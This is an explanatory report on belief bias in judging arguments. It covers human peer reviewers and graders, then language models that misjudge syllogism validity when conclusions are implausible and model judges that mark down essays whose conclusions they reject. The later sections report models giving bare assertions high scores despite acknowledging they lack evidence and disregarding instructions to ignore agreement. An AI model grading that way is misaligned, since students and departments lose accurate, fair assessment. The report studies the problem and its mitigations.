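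In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent versions of one manuscript to 75 journal reviewers. Every version described the same procedure, but some reported results that agreed with the reviewers' theoretical outlook, some reported results that contradicted it, and others had mixed results or none. Reviewers who saw supportive results typically recommended accepting the manuscript with moderate revisions, while those who saw contrary results typically recommended rejecting or heavily revising it. Reviewers who saw contrary results also rated the methods lower.

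Mahoney had accidentally left a small inconsistency in the manuscript. About 71 per cent of the reviewers who received results that contradicted their views noticed it, compared with 25 per cent of those who received results that supported their views. The reviewers who criticised the mistake were right, so an author's appeal against their comments would have failed, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the two groups. However, the groups were small, and reviewers who read the same version often disagreed with one another.

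Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind in 2010, with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. One version of their manuscript reported a difference between two treatments and the other reported none. About 97 per cent of reviewers recommended publishing the version that reported a difference, compared with 80 per cent for the other. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave them an average score of 8.2 out of 10 in the first version and 7.5 in the second. They also caught about twice as many of the planted errors in the version that reported no difference. The experiment only partly replicates Mahoney's, because it shows a preference for positive findings, which reviewers may favour whatever they believed beforehand.

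Reviewers' politics can also affect their judgements. In 1975 Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz asked psychologists to assess a report comparing the mental health of left-wing student activists with that of other students. One version favoured the activists and the other did not. According to Peters (2019), in *Implicit bias, ideological bias, and epistemic risks in philosophy*, left-leaning psychologists found the report more publishable when it fitted their politics. He also cites a 1985 study by Ceci and two colleagues, in which reviewers were more likely to reject research proposals that threatened their political outlook.

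Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, describe in general terms how politics distorts research. They draw on a review by Clark and Winegard, who argue that social scientists are too sceptical of theories and data that challenge liberal positions. Such scepticism would be hard to detect in a single review of a paper.

Studies of graduate admissions vary the applicant's identity instead of an argument's conclusion, and their results conflict. In 1986 Gartner found that conservative Christian applicants to psychology programmes received worse evaluations than other applicants with identical academic qualifications. A 2014 study by Fosse, Freese and Gross found no bias against conservatives, although Peters points to criticisms of its design.

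Beliefs outside politics have similar effects. Koehler surveyed practising scientists, who were parapsychologists and sceptics about extrasensory perception, and found that they rated research more highly when they agreed with its results. Agreement affected their general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. In 2010 Hergovich, Schott and Burger asked psychologists to rate invented abstracts of studies with similar methods. When the topic was astrology, they gave better ratings to studies whose findings went against it.

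Reviewers may reasonably be suspicious of surprising results, but that does not excuse them for missing errors printed in the manuscript because they like the result. Their tendency to find more errors when they dislike the result is also the finding most likely to carry over to philosophy, where the grader can see almost all of the work. If it did, graders would produce longer and more accurate lists of faults for essays whose conclusions they reject.

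### Everyday arguments

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known study of how people judge evidence they dislike. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the findings for half of the students, so neither method was always paired with the same result.

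The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that agreed with them about three points higher than the other, and opponents rated the one that agreed with them about two points higher. Students also said that reading both studies had strengthened their original opinions, but this finding has held up less well. In 1993 Miller and colleagues again found that people gave better ratings to evidence they agreed with. When they measured attitudes directly instead of asking people whether their opinions had changed, however, they did not find that opinions had strengthened. Marks depend on how a grader rates an argument, so the weaker finding matters less here.

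In 1996, Kari Edwards and Edward Smith studied arguments instead of research reports. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion on an issue such as the death penalty. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and judged them to be weaker, as the selective scrutiny account of belief bias would predict. Like a student essay, a one-premise argument leaves a lot unstated.

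Peters describes a similar result from a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge, who used arguments about affirmative action and gun control. People who already supported affirmative action disparaged the arguments against it and rated the arguments for it as stronger.

Ditto's *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* combined 51 experiments that compared how more than 18,000 people rated otherwise identical information when it supported or challenged their politics. People rated the information more favorably when it supported their politics, with an average correlation of about 0.25, or roughly half a standard deviation. Liberals and conservatives were nearly equally biased, and the pattern was consistent across political topics and experimental methods.

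The marks in the experiment by Malouff and colleagues had a standard deviation of about nine, so half a standard deviation would be nearly five marks out of 100, which would often change an essay's class. This is only a rough guide to what a department might look for, because most people in the experiments were not professional graders and were judging political information.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West designed their Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997, to measure how individuals differ, which an average effect does not show. In each item, a fictional character called Dale gives an opinion and a reason for it, a critic replies, and Dale answers the critic. People first say how far they agree with the opinions and later rate the strength of Dale's answers. Stanovich and West compared these ratings with those of a panel of mostly philosophy professors. They used regression, a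 statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate how closely each person's ratings followed the experts' after accounting for that person's prior opinions.

Among nearly 350 students, those with higher cognitive ability and more open-minded thinking judged arguments more like the experts did. The agreement score mainly measures how well someone tells good arguments from bad ones. A low score could come from belief bias or from confusion about what makes an argument strong.

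The test has a further problem if the graders being tested are philosophers. Its standard of quality is expert opinion, and if most of the experts share a belief, their ratings may already include the penalty the test is meant to detect. A grader who marked unpopular arguments fairly would then seem to be making mistakes.

### What surveys of philosophers can show

Evidence about philosophers consists mostly of what they say about one another. Peters defines ideological bias to include biased judgments of arguments and conclusions as well as of people. He suggests that if philosophers have this bias, it probably leads to lower marks for some excellent conservative students. He models this argument on one that the philosopher Jennifer Saul made about gender and race, and he reports no data on marks.

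He does report two surveys of attitudes. In one, 79 per cent of American philosophy professors called themselves liberal and 4 per cent conservative. In the other, George Yancey asked 160 American philosophers how learning a job applicant's politics would affect their willingness to accept that person. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, they gave Democrats an average of 4.25 and Republicans 3.70. Only about 28 per cent of those invited replied, and a half-point preference between job applicants does not show how the same people would mark an essay.

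Shields and Dunn interviewed 153 conservative professors in six disciplines, including philosophy, and many described colleagues openly ridiculing their values. One philosopher had hidden his politics until he got tenure. Peters warns that such reports are anecdotal and that conservatives may have an interest in presenting themselves as victims. An informal survey on the philosophy website Daily Nous drew 132 responses about ideas that students are protected from or that faculty are afraid to defend. Popular answers included criticisms of feminism and affirmative action.

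In 2020 Peters, Nathan Honeycutt, Andreas De Block and Lee Jussim published a larger international survey of 794 people in philosophy. About 75 per cent leaned left, 14 per cent leaned right and 11 per cent were moderates. Respondents across the political spectrum reported hostility, occasionally from their own side. About half thought ideological discrimination was unjustified, but a significant minority said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics.

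These answers do not measure whether people mark arguments down for their conclusions. Someone who ridicules a view at dinner may still grade an essay defending it fairly, perhaps by taking extra care, while someone polite to everyone may find unpopular arguments weak. Hostility to people also differs from disbelief in their conclusions, because a paper's conclusion may not reflect its author's politics. A left-leaning philosopher might defend a conservative conclusion, and a conservative might write about the metaphysics of time.

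The surveys show how equal bias on both sides could produce unequal results. Suppose every left-leaning grader takes five marks off essays with right-wing conclusions, every right-leaning grader does the same to essays with left-wing conclusions, and moderates are fair. If graders' politics matched the 2020 survey, an essay with a right-wing conclusion would lose 3.75 marks on average, and one with a left-wing conclusion would lose 0.7. The gap arises only because there are more left-leaning graders. The same arithmetic applies to any conclusion that most philosophers reject, political or not.

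Expert raters with opposing views have scored the same philosophical critiques, but those critiques were not in matched pairs. It is therefore an open question whether philosophy instructors penalise unpopular conclusions, and by how much.

### Why the results differ

Expertise doesn't seem to explain why teachers were less biased than the students who read about the death penalty, since Mahoney's reviewers were experts too, and the graders in the halo experiment had marked over a thousand assignments each on average. Stanovich and West later found that intelligence helped people tell good arguments from bad but did little to stop them favouring their own side. Peters cites a review by Mercier and Sperber which concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, is stronger in more sophisticated thinkers.

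Philosophers have unusual practice at taking implausible arguments seriously, which could reduce the penalty, but philosophical training does not remove every bias. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which philosophers read moral scenarios affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. A philosopher who has spent years attacking a position may also have stronger opinions about it than a student does, and among Koehler's graduate students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

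The teacher's incentives are another possible explanation. Al-Gharbi argues that instructors dislike disputes over grades, want good teaching evaluations and tend to attribute an undergraduate's disagreement to inexperience. They have more reason, he says, to resist a colleague or doctoral student, who may stay for years and can damage the reputation of their research. If he is right, a department that finds no penalty in first-year essays should not assume there is none for doctoral theses and journal submissions. He infers this from academic incentives, however, and nobody has compared how the same philosophers treat the same conclusion at each level.

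Rubrics, which tell graders what to look for, could also matter. The education researcher David Quinn had 1,549 teachers judge identical pieces of writing that appeared to be by either a Black or a white child. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to place the writing at or above grade level if they thought the child was white, according to The Hechinger Report. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* reports that standardised rubrics can reduce this kind of bias. Koehler's finding that agreement affected general judgments more than specific ones is consistent with this. But the graders in the halo experiment had specific criteria, including sentence structure and spelling, and their marks still differed. They gave one overall mark for writing, which a general impression may have influenced.

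Graders who guess the purpose of a study may correct for a bias they would otherwise show. Malouff and colleagues suggest this as a reason some grading experiments find no bias, though they know of no evidence for it. A teaching assistant given a political essay by researchers has an obvious reason to be careful. Some academics are less guarded, however, and in a survey of 800 psychologists by Inbar and Lammers, one in six said they would be inclined to discriminate against conservatives when inviting them to symposia or reviewing their work. Quinn's experiment gives another reason not to rely on what graders reveal about themselves, because teachers' scores on tests of racial attitudes were unrelated to how differently they graded Black and white children.

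The type of conclusion probably matters too, though nobody has tested this in philosophy. A political conclusion suggests which side the writer is on, and a grader may react to the side more than to the claim. The claim that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of tables, offends almost nobody, so graders could mark an argument for it more generously than an argument against affirmative action. But they may also find the claim about tables far less believable, and belief affected how students judged syllogisms about cigarettes and millionaires, where politics played no part. Some conclusions, such as the claim that having children is wrong, are both hard to believe and personally offensive to many readers. A grader who is fair to essays denying that tables exist may not be fair to essays defending conclusions of this kind.

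## How language models judge validity when the conclusion is implausible

Language models often call a valid argument invalid when its conclusion is implausible, at least when they have to answer immediately. If they write out their reasoning first, most of this bias disappears, and in some tests what remains is too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the evidence comes from syllogisms about things like dogs and trees, so it covers only validity, which is one of the criteria a philosophy grader uses.

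### The first comparison with people

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same reasoning problems. Newer systems have since replaced the models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers wrote new problems because published ones might have been in the models' training text. They kept each logical form fixed and changed the content, so that the correct answer agreed with common knowledge in one version and conflicted with it in another. A third version used nonsense words. Suppose all students are readers and some readers write essays. People often accept the conclusion that some students write essays, although it does not follow, since the essay writers might all be non-students.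 They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form in which "are professors" replaces "write essays".

There were three tasks:

- **Simple inference.** People and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both did well, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.
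- **Syllogisms.** People and models judged whether arguments were valid. Both were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions.
- **The Wason selection task.** People and models did better when the rule they had to test described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

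People and models tended to accept syllogisms with believable conclusions whether or not they were valid, and this caused most of their errors. Validity affected their answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. This interaction was significant for people and for three of the five models, and it also appeared in the human experiments of 1983.

People and models also tended to find the same syllogisms difficult, even among syllogisms of the same kind. A confusing argument may therefore mislead both human and model graders, so their agreement that an argument is bad doesn't prove that it is.

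Two later studies extended these findings. In 2024 Leonardo Bertolazzi, Albert Gatt and Raffaella Bernardi asked models to choose the conclusion that followed from a syllogism's premises, and the models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed. In 2025 Balappanawar and colleagues found content effects in several rules of propositional logic, which deals with words like "if", "or" and "not". Philosophers use these rules more than they use syllogisms, as in the sceptic's argument about hands, which depends on an "if".

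### Answering immediately and reasoning first

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families and reported results separately for each kind of error. They built 1,280 syllogisms from every pair of premise types and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats".

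Each model judged 384 of these syllogisms under two conditions. In one, it had to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". In the other, it was told to reason step by step before answering. The table shows how often four of the models accepted each kind of argument, in per cent.

| Model | Condition | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
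| Qwen2.5-7B | Immediate | 100 | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step by step | 96 | 71 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Immediate | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step by step | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Immediate | 96 | 90 | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Step by step | 99 | 87 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma3-27B | Immediate | 99 | 75 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemma3-27B | Step by step | 100 | 99 | 6 | 3 |

When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but wrongly rejected 39 per cent of those with an implausible one. It also wrongly accepted 33 per cent of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Seven of the ten models made the first error more often than the second, whereas people and older models mainly made the second. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model will err in the same way as people and older models did.

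Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by comparing models' accuracy on arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions. When the conclusion was plausible, Qwen2.5-32B was 39 percentage points more accurate on valid arguments and about 31 points less accurate on invalid ones, an average effect of 35 points. Across the ten models, this average ranged from 6 to 42 points when models answered immediately and from about zero to 15 when they reasoned step by step.

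Reasoning before answering did not help every model. The average for Qwen3-32B stayed at 6 points, and the model rejected slightly more valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it reasoned first. Small models were also sensitive to wording. With some versions of the step-by-step instructions, Qwen2.5-7B answered without reasoning. A department that tells a model judge to reason before marking should check that the model follows the instruction.

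### Validity and plausibility inside a model

To find out why plausibility affects these answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before each model answered, then subtracted the average for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" ones. The result can be pictured as an arrow pointing from "invalid" to "valid".

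The researchers made a second vector from a task in which the models judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true. It pointed from "false" to "true". For both vectors, they grouped the activations by the models' answers, even when these were wrong, because they wanted to know how the models distinguished the categories.

They then used the arrows to change the answers, a method called activation steering. They added the validity arrow to a model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". Steering in some of the later layers reversed nearly every answer, while steering in the early layers reversed almost none.

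The validity and plausibility arrows pointed in similar directions. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the researchers studied most closely, their cosine similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers also made arrows for two unrelated judgments, whether a request was harmless and which of two terms was more general. Their similarity to the validity arrow was between −0.17 and 0.13. The task about general terms used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms and also had two possible answers, so shared vocabulary and a two-answer format can't easily explain why the validity and plausibility arrows were so close.

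Models whose two arrows were more alike tended to be more biased. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and instructions, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger. But similarity cannot fully explain the bias, because step-by-step reasoning reduced it without making the arrows less alike. In Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning left fewer cases close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", which might be why plausibility changed fewer answers.

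The strongest evidence comes from using each arrow on the other task. Adding or subtracting the plausibility arrow while a model judged validity often flipped its answers, and the validity arrow often flipped its judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three quarters of the answers at at least one layer. So a change in what a model treats as plausible can change what it judges valid. The experiment doesn't show how large that influence is in normal use, because the researchers shifted the activations by the full difference between an average "true" and an average "false".

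Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so a model has little chance to learn the difference between validity and truth. Philosophers often write valid arguments whose premises they reject, so training on more philosophical text might help, but this is untested.

### Steering a model away from the bias

The same method can reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it judged validity and subtracted its average activations while it judged truth. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms.

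For Qwen2.5-32B, the average content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was plausible. A department might still prefer this change because it would be fairer to students with unpopular views.

Steering reduced the content effect for Qwen3-14B from 21 points to 4. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, but it lists the same 96.7 for the model's step-by-step answers without steering, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The researchers chose which layer to steer by comparing the results, so the method would probably work less well on new problems.

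Marco Valentino and colleagues (2026) built their steering vectors from a different contrast, between activations that led to correct answers and activations that led to answers biased by content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as conditional, meaning that the steering for each problem depends on the examples most similar to it.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a department cannot use it on a commercial model that it reaches only through a website. With an open model, the department would still need to check that a steering vector built from syllogisms about dogs works on arguments about ethics.

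### The 2026 competition

SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing systems, ran a task in 2026 on separating validity from plausibility. The training data consisted of 960 English syllogisms labelled for both. In one, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow from them. Competitors could enter four versions of the task, which used syllogisms in English or in 12 languages, with or without irrelevant premises mixed in.

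The organisers combined accuracy and content effect into one score, with both on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

At least nine systems scored a perfect 100 on the plain English version. Several did so by limiting what the language model had to do. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching and a language model to identify each syllogism's form, then checked whether it was one of the 24 valid forms. Muhamad and colleagues also scored 100 with much the same method. Once such a system has identified the form correctly, the conclusion's plausibility cannot affect the verdict.

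Other teams relied more on the model itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced real things, and reached 96.3 per cent accuracy. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that took a vote among models and used a logic program when the vote was three to two. The team had noticed that close votes often coincided with errors caused by content, so disagreement between model judges might be a useful sign that a person should check an argument.

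The competition's measure of content effect counts response bias as well as belief bias, because it includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Suppose a model judges every valid argument correctly and 80 per cent of invalid ones, regardless of what they are about. It has no belief bias, but its content effect would be 10.

The measure also ignores the direction of each difference, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what an unbiased model would score. If its accuracy is *a* (as a fraction) and there are *N* arguments of each of the four kinds, the expected content effect is about:

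200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ π*N*)

The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 of each kind, so even an unbiased model with 98 per cent accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.3. That alone would reduce its score to about 45. In a simulation, Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would have. One or two of the 35 ranked systems would be expected to do so by chance. But with so few arguments, the test could miss a real bias of several points.

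Muhamad and colleagues provide the best evidence about a recent commercial model. They also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the syllogisms without their parsing system. The last column of the table shows what an unbiased model with the same accuracy would average, calculated using the formula with 48 arguments of each kind.

| Version of the task | Accuracy (%) | Measured content effect | Expected without bias |
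|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 95.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 languages | 96.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 12 languages, irrelevant premises | 87.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

On plain English syllogisms, the measured content effect is almost exactly what chance would produce. It is slightly higher on the harder versions, which could reflect a small remaining bias, but the differences are well within the margin of error for a test this size. The same researchers' preliminary experiment with unprocessed English syllogisms gave a much worse result, 92.1 per cent accuracy and a content effect of 10.6, so a single run of one model is weak evidence either way.

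Muhamad and colleagues print only one example of Gemini's plausibility bias in English, and it may not be an error. The premises were that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion was that some vehicles are bikes. The official answer was "invalid", apparently because the argument does not have the structure of a proper syllogism. But the competition assumed that "all" implies "some", so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues found similar disputes, as well as plainly wrong labels in the training data. When a model makes only three or four mistakes, one wrong entry in the answer key can noticeably change its measured bias.

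Small models still show a clear content effect. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small model trained to reason before answering, judge 500 syllogisms by itself. It was 84.2 per cent accurate and had a content effect of 14.7, whereas an unbiased model would have averaged about 3.7. Translating the arguments into logical notation and having the model judge the formulas raised the content effect to 20.2. The formulas still contained English words such as "computer", so the notation did not hide what the arguments were about.

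These results suggest that belief bias on textbook syllogisms is large in models that answer immediately, smaller in most models that reason first, and perhaps negligible in the better commercial ones. The tests didn't include the strongest current systems, which could do better.

### From validity to essay marks

A poor result on a validity test is a good reason not to let a model mark validity in essays. Even a small bias can matter when an argument has many steps. Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step, wrongly rejected about 7 per cent of valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 1 per cent of those with plausible ones. If it made errors at those rates independently on each step of a valid ten-step argument, it would wrongly reject at least one step about 51 per cent of the time when every step was implausible, compared with 13 per cent when every step was plausible. The gap would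 be smaller in most essays, because only a few steps would be implausible.

A good result is less informative, because the model could be reacting to a premise instead of the conclusion. In these syllogisms, a valid argument for an implausible conclusion usually has an obviously false premise, such as "All canines are cats". A good philosophical argument for an unpopular view often has premises that each seem plausible, and doing well on the syllogisms doesn't show that a model can judge such an argument well.

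The conclusions differ too, since Bertolazzi and colleagues made their plausibility vector from statements about things like flowers and warships. Models might treat unpopular moral claims as false in the same way, or they might react to them because of something else they have learned, such as a tendency to avoid controversy.

The systems with perfect scores would help little with essays, because few philosophical arguments fit one of the 24 forms. More general logic programs can check arguments like the sceptic's, but a person or a model first has to translate the essay into premises. A model can make an unpopular argument invalid at this stage by leaving out an unstated premise that it would have supplied for a popular one. The program would then correctly report that the translated argument is invalid, without detecting the bias in the translation.

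Finally, the tests specify exactly what the model should judge, and a model that judges validity correctly can still be unfair on another criterion. For example, it could recognise every valid argument for an unpopular conclusion and still unfairly mark down the essays containing those arguments as unclear.

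## How language models grade arguments and essays they disagree with

Model judges often give a text lower marks when they disagree with its conclusion, even when instructed to ignore whether they agree. In the main study of the problem, well-written essays with harmful conclusions lost between 0.24 and 3.40 points, depending on the model. But those conclusions were falsehoods and stereotypes, and an essay defending a stereotype may deserve a low mark for its premises. There is less evidence about conclusions that well-informed people dispute, and it is harder to interpret.

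Saying that a model disagrees with a claim means only that training has made it likely to call the claim false or wrong.

### One-sentence claims

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConvinceQA, a dataset for testing whether model judges can separate how well a text argues from whether they agree with it. It contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful (many are stereotypes about social groups) and 473 are subjective. The models rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and the researchers controlled each argument's stance so they could compare a model's ratings of similar arguments for opposite positions.

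The simplest test leaves out the argument. A model grades a one-sentence unsupported claim, such as "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19", and separately grades the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can". Human raters gave both sentences 1 out of 7 because neither contains an argument. One model gave the first sentence 1 and the second 6, and praised the second for relying on evidence, although that sentence cites none.

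On the harmful claims, the models scored the negated sentence higher than the original. The average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with GPT-4o-mini at 1.57 and DeepSeek v3.2 at 2.51. On misinformation, Tulu-3 had a gap of up to 3.42 points.

This test can only detect marks that are too high, because a sentence with no argument already deserves the lowest mark. The gap therefore comes from models giving too many marks to sentences they agree with. Zahraei and colleagues also report models marking good arguments too low, which would directly hurt an essay defending an unpopular view. Well-crafted arguments against a model's position could get 1 or 2, while bare assertions of that position got 6 or 7.

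The human baseline also comes from an easy task. Raters can see that a sentence contains no argument without judging how strong an argument is, so their success doesn't show that people would mark essays fairly. In the experiments on everyday arguments, people rated arguments they disagreed with as weaker.

The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. In the fully trained version of Tulu-3, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.38 and 2.48 points across all four prompts. According to the study's project page, instructions to ignore agreement made the bias worse in 35 to 43 per cent of conditions. If the instructions had no effect, the gap would still widen by chance in about half of the conditions, so they may have helped slightly on average.

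The researchers examined the explanations models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or more. In 88 per cent of these, the model acknowledged that the claim lacked evidence but gave it a high score anyway, typically because the claim was true or widely accepted. In another 11 per cent it appealed to an unnamed consensus, and in 1 per cent it cited specific studies that the assertion never mentioned. A model can therefore comment accurately on an essay and still give it the wrong mark.

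The scores for individual models come from the project page. The abstract of the paper by Zahraei and colleagues has the same dataset size and 88 per cent figure, but no scores by model.

Tulu-3's developers released versions from three successive stages of training, so the researchers could measure the gap after each one. The gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after the first stage, in which the model learns from sample answers. It rose to 3.29 after the second, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one labelled as better, and was 3.14 after the third, which rewards answers that a program can check. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap more to the training data than to the training method, but the second stage changed both, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

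### Essays and debates

Zahraei and colleagues also ran tests that are closer to how a department would use a model judge. Using 100 harmful claims and 100 pieces of misinformation, they asked seven models to rate the quality of well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In a debate task, one speaker defended the true side and the other the false side in speeches with the same structure. They swapped the order of the speakers to check that order did not explain the result. In a fact-checking task, they gave each model a document that supported a claim and measured how often the model relied on its own beliefs instead of the document.

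The project page gives results on all these tasks for four models. The first three result columns in the table are in points and concern harmful claims, while the last concerns misinformation.

| Model | Gap on one-sentence claims | Penalty on well-written essays | Advantage of the true side in debates | Document overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39 |
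| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89 |

Tulu-3.1-8B took 1.29 points off the essays, and Aya-Expanse-8B favoured the true side in debates by 1.45 points. If the essay scale also ran from 1 to 7, Gemma's penalty would be more than half the range.

The four models in the table had almost the same gap on one-sentence claims, but their essay penalties differed by a factor of 14. In fact-checking, Llama overrode the document 89 per cent of the time, yet it barely penalised the essays. GPT-4o-mini overrode the document far less often but took nearly three points off the essays. A department therefore cannot assume that a model judge will treat essays the way it treats short claims or fact-checking.

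An essay penalty is the difference between two essays' marks, so it does not show whether the model marked one down or the other up. The 1983 syllogism experiments have the same limitation. Paired essays can also differ in quality even when they have the same structure. If one essay argues that a stereotype is true, its evidence is probably worse than the other's.

Asking a model to reason first removes most of its belief bias on syllogisms, but it was less reliable in these tasks. It increased the bias in 40 per cent of conditions, which is fewer than chance would produce if reasoning made no difference. In one case, though, OLMo's preference for the true side in debates over harmful claims rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points. In their written reasoning, models cited factual accuracy instead of the structure of the speeches. A syllogism gives a model something definite to check, whereas reasoning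 about a debate may give it more opportunities to bring in what it already believes.

Marking guides could have the same problem as the documents in the fact-checking task. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. If a guide treats an argument for an unpopular conclusion as a good answer, the department should check that the model follows the guide.

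### Whether the models are only tracking truth

A sensible reader would also find the true sentence more convincing than the false one, because bleach does not cure COVID-19. The models might be using truth as a sign of quality. If so, they might grade an essay on a disputed question fairly.

This does not justify the scores of a model instructed to judge only rhetoric, but it could explain them, and it would make them a poor guide to philosophy.

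Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that there would be no facts about him for a model to track. They trained OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The score it gave the bare assertion "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score it gave a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. When they instead trained the model on 836 documents criticising him, the score it gave "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These were some of the largest changes, and the reported averages moved by about 1.0 to 1.7 points.

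The experiment shows that training can change how a model scores the same text. If a department trained a grading model on its own lecture notes, the model might start to favour the lecturer's opinions.

This test answers the defence less well. Someone who had read 1,002 documents praising Anvik and nothing else about him would have good reason to think he was smart. The model may likewise have been using apparent truth as a sign of quality, based on false information about what was true. A stronger test would use conclusions that a model treats as objectionable but not as false.

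The size of the effect is also hard to generalize to ordinary models. The researchers trained the model on the favourable documents 40 times and the critical ones 500 times, although the critical documents had already had an effect after 100 passes. They also used a different training method for each set. The largest changes may be partly noise. Before the critical training, the model gave "Soriel Anvik is selfish" a 1 and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, perhaps under different prompts, although it had no information about him.

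Another of the study's examples is harder to explain as tracking truth, because both claims in it are obviously correct. Gemma-2-9B gave 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 to "White people should be allowed to own property", with the explanation that the second claim perpetuates racism. The low score seems to reflect what the second sentence resembles, or the kind of person who might write it. A model that graded philosophy essays this way could mark down a defensible conclusion because it sounds like an offensive one.

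The researchers attribute such results to safety training, which teaches models what to refuse. One widely used dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 42 claims of white superiority for models to refuse and no claims of Black superiority. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data and retraining a model.

### Questions without an agreed answer

The 473 subjective claims in ConvinceQA are closer to philosophy than the rest, but the project page's tables of scores do not cover them, and the essay and debate tasks did not include them. The finding that no prompt removed the bias also applies only to harmful claims and misinformation. In the page's one example of bare assertions about values, GPT-4o-mini gave 5 to the sentence "Atheists are moral", 3 to the same claim about Muslims and 2 to the same claim about Jews. So a model's preferences can affect its scores when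 there is no established fact to base them on, at least when the text contains no argument.

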